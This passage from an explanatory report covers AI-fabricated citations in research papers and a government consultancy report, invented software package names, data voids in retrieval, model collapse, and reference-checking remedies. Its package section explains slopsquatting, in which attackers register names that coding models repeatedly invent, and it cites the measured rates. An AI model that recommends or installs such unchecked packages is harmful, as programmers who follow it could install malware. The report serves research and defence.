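The volume of submissions makes enforcement harder. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets (Boboris, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, 2026). On 1 October arXiv tightened its limit on how often authors can submit, but submissions rose to 42,000 that month (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026).

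Conferences have begun checking references. Badalova and Mayr report that ACL 2026, a conference on language technology, found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers during its final checks. The ICLR conference has hired GPTZero to check future submissions, according to the company's chief executive (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*).

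Some journals have set heavy penalties. Yue (2026) reports in *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制* that the Chinese journal *Science Technology and Engineering* announced in October that it would reject or retract papers with forged references and refuse further work from all their authors for three to five years, or permanently. Its definition of forgery includes citing a real work for something it doesn't contain, which a database search can't detect.

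Penalties may do little to deter people who don't expect to publish again or don't know the rules. Zhao and colleagues report that in about a third of arXiv papers with hallucinated references, the senior author had no earlier publications.

### A paid report with invented sources

In 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte Australia on a computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients. An academic who knew the subject noticed references to works that didn't exist. The government published a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a GPT-4o-based tool, and Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee. GPTZero later counted 19 hallucinations among the report's 141 citations.

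Neither the firm's review nor the client's caught the errors before publication. Other authors treat government reports as authoritative, even though they are rarely peer reviewed, so false references in them may spread more easily than those in an obscure paper.

### Invented software packages

Programmers build software from packages, pieces of code that other people have written. They install a package by typing its name, and a public registry supplies the code. Models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist.

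For *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 code samples, and found 205,474 different invented package names. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. When the researchers repeated some of the prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names came back every time and 39% never did.

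A package name that a model invents only once is usually harmless, because the installation fails. But the main registries let anyone register an unused name. If models keep suggesting the same nonexistent package, an attacker can publish malicious code under that name, and the next programmer who follows the suggestion will install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The share of invented packages ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%. The best models had therefore hardly improved on their 2024 predecessors, although the one open model had caught up with the commercial ones. All five models invented the same 104 names. These made up less than 5% of the distinct invented names but 42% of all uses of invented names, so an attacker would need only a few names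 to reach users of several companies' models.

Within roughly six months, real packages appeared under about 1% of the invented names (25 of 2,282), and at least one contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others to reserve the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had already removed for containing malware. The models had no search tools in this test, so a coding assistant that looks up packages before using them could make fewer of these errors.

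Churilov's earlier figures were also too high. Checking every name against the live registries lowered each model's rate by about a fifth, mostly because some packages are installed under one name and imported into code under another.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a coding assistant that checks each package named in a model's answer and requests a new answer if any package looks invented. An existence check fails once an attacker registers the invented name. A safer check would also cover the package's age, publisher and number of users.

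### When only unreliable pages exist

Retrieval can turn a false web page into an answer with a citation. A search engine can rank only the pages that exist, so if every page on a topic is unreliable, the top result will be too. The model then summarises that page and links to it. Because the link is genuine and the page supports the sentence, the false answer would pass the citation accuracy tests described earlier.

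Chatbots that search the web are most likely to repeat false claims about new rumours, obscure people and products, and made-up terms. Established outlets have little reason to write about a rumour until it spreads, so for the first few days the sites promoting it may be the only ones covering it. Researchers call this lack of reliable coverage a data void. It helps explain why the chatbots NewsGuard tested could repeat more false claims after they gained web search.

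If someone asks about a nonexistent chemical process, an empty search result suggests that the process may not exist. That evidence disappears once a single website publishes a confident description of it, perhaps written by another chatbot. If five more sites copy the description, the model can cite six pages that all derive from one invention. Additional sources make a claim more credible only if they are independent of one another.

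A model can attribute a claim to whoever is making it and add that no independent source supports it, rather than simply repeat it. To do this, it has to evaluate a page's quality as well as its relevance.

### Does training on model-written text increase errors?

Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will learn today's hallucinations, because developers often train on the same open archives of papers. The worry is reasonable, but their audit doesn't test it.

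The best-known evidence for harm comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024). The researchers trained each generation of a small language model on text produced by the previous one. Each generation fitted the original human text less well, and rare content tended to disappear first, so one-off facts would be especially vulnerable. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original text in the training data.

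Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the experiment was unrealistic because the web keeps its old text when new text arrives. In a simple mathematical model, they show that error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each one trains only on its predecessor's output. If the synthetic data accumulate alongside the original data, the error never exceeds

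$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\frac1{16}+\dots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64$$

times its initial level. They found the same contrast when they trained small language models.

Both papers measure how well a model fits its data, not how factually accurate it is. A model could keep fitting human text well and still learn a particular false claim because many pages repeat it. A false claim on hundreds of pages would resemble a well-documented fact, such as the name of a country's capital. These copied errors would add to the ones that the statistical argument predicts.

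Model-written text can also make a model more accurate if it is checked before training. TruthRL, for example, trained models on their own answers and reduced errors by penalising the wrong ones. The risk therefore comes mainly from unchecked text. Leading models have become better at answering obscure questions while model-written text has spread online, so any harm so far has been smaller than the gains from other improvements. Measuring that harm would require training otherwise identical models, adding known false claims in realistic proportions to the training data of some but not others.

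### What breaks the loop

Checking references before publication stops new inventions and also prevents people from copying them. Suppose that without checks, $N$ newly invented references would reach print each year, and each published one would lead to an average of $R$ further copies, with $R$ below 1. The eventual total is $N/(1-R)$. If a check catches a share $k$ of all false references, new or copied, the total becomes

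$$\frac{N(1-k)}{1-R(1-k)}.$$

With 1,000 newly invented references and $R=0.5$, the total without checks is 2,000. A check that catches half reduces the total to 667, a fall of two thirds. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured $R$, but an early check helps more when people copy false references more often.

Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference for about four cents a paper. At that rate, scanning all of arXiv's September submissions would have cost only about $1,600. Following up the warnings would take far more work. Those submissions would contain about 1.2 million references at arXiv's usual average of 30 per paper, so even a checker that wrongly flagged only 1% of real references would raise about 12,000 false alarms in a month. It makes more sense for authors to run the check before submitting, because they can clear up a false alarm by opening the paper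 they cited.

Search tools can also prevent models from inventing references. Tay describes a design where the software gives each retrieved paper a label, the model cites papers only by label, and ordinary code rejects any label that isn't on the list. Tay checked 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found no invented ones. According to a late-November headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". Wider use of such tools could make that true, but papers take months to appear, and the *Lancet* audit's rate was still rising in early 2026.

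All these checks depend on registries that contain only real works. An entry that a search engine created from a reference list shows only that somebody cited the work, not that the work exists. A record that the publisher deposited is better evidence. Software registries can also block names that models keep inventing. PyPI, the main registry for Python, told Churilov that under its existing rules only 41 of the more than 100 Python names on his earlier list could be registered.

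Publishers rarely correct papers with fabricated references. According to Lin, they had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the papers in which the *Lancet* audit found such references. Even an attempted correction can fail. Retraction Watch (2026) describes a medical article in which 12 of the 14 references didn't exist. When the site contacted the author, she first supplied a replacement list with more nonexistent works, then one with real references.

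Correcting a paper that cites a nonexistent work does not remove the search engine's entry for that work or correct other papers that copied the reference. After finding hallucinated citations, the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* took the unusual step of writing to the scholars falsely named in them, Retraction Watch reported in *Above and beyond* (2026). Publishers could do something similar automatically by sending each deleted reference to the main indexes, which could remove the entry and alert everyone who has cited it.
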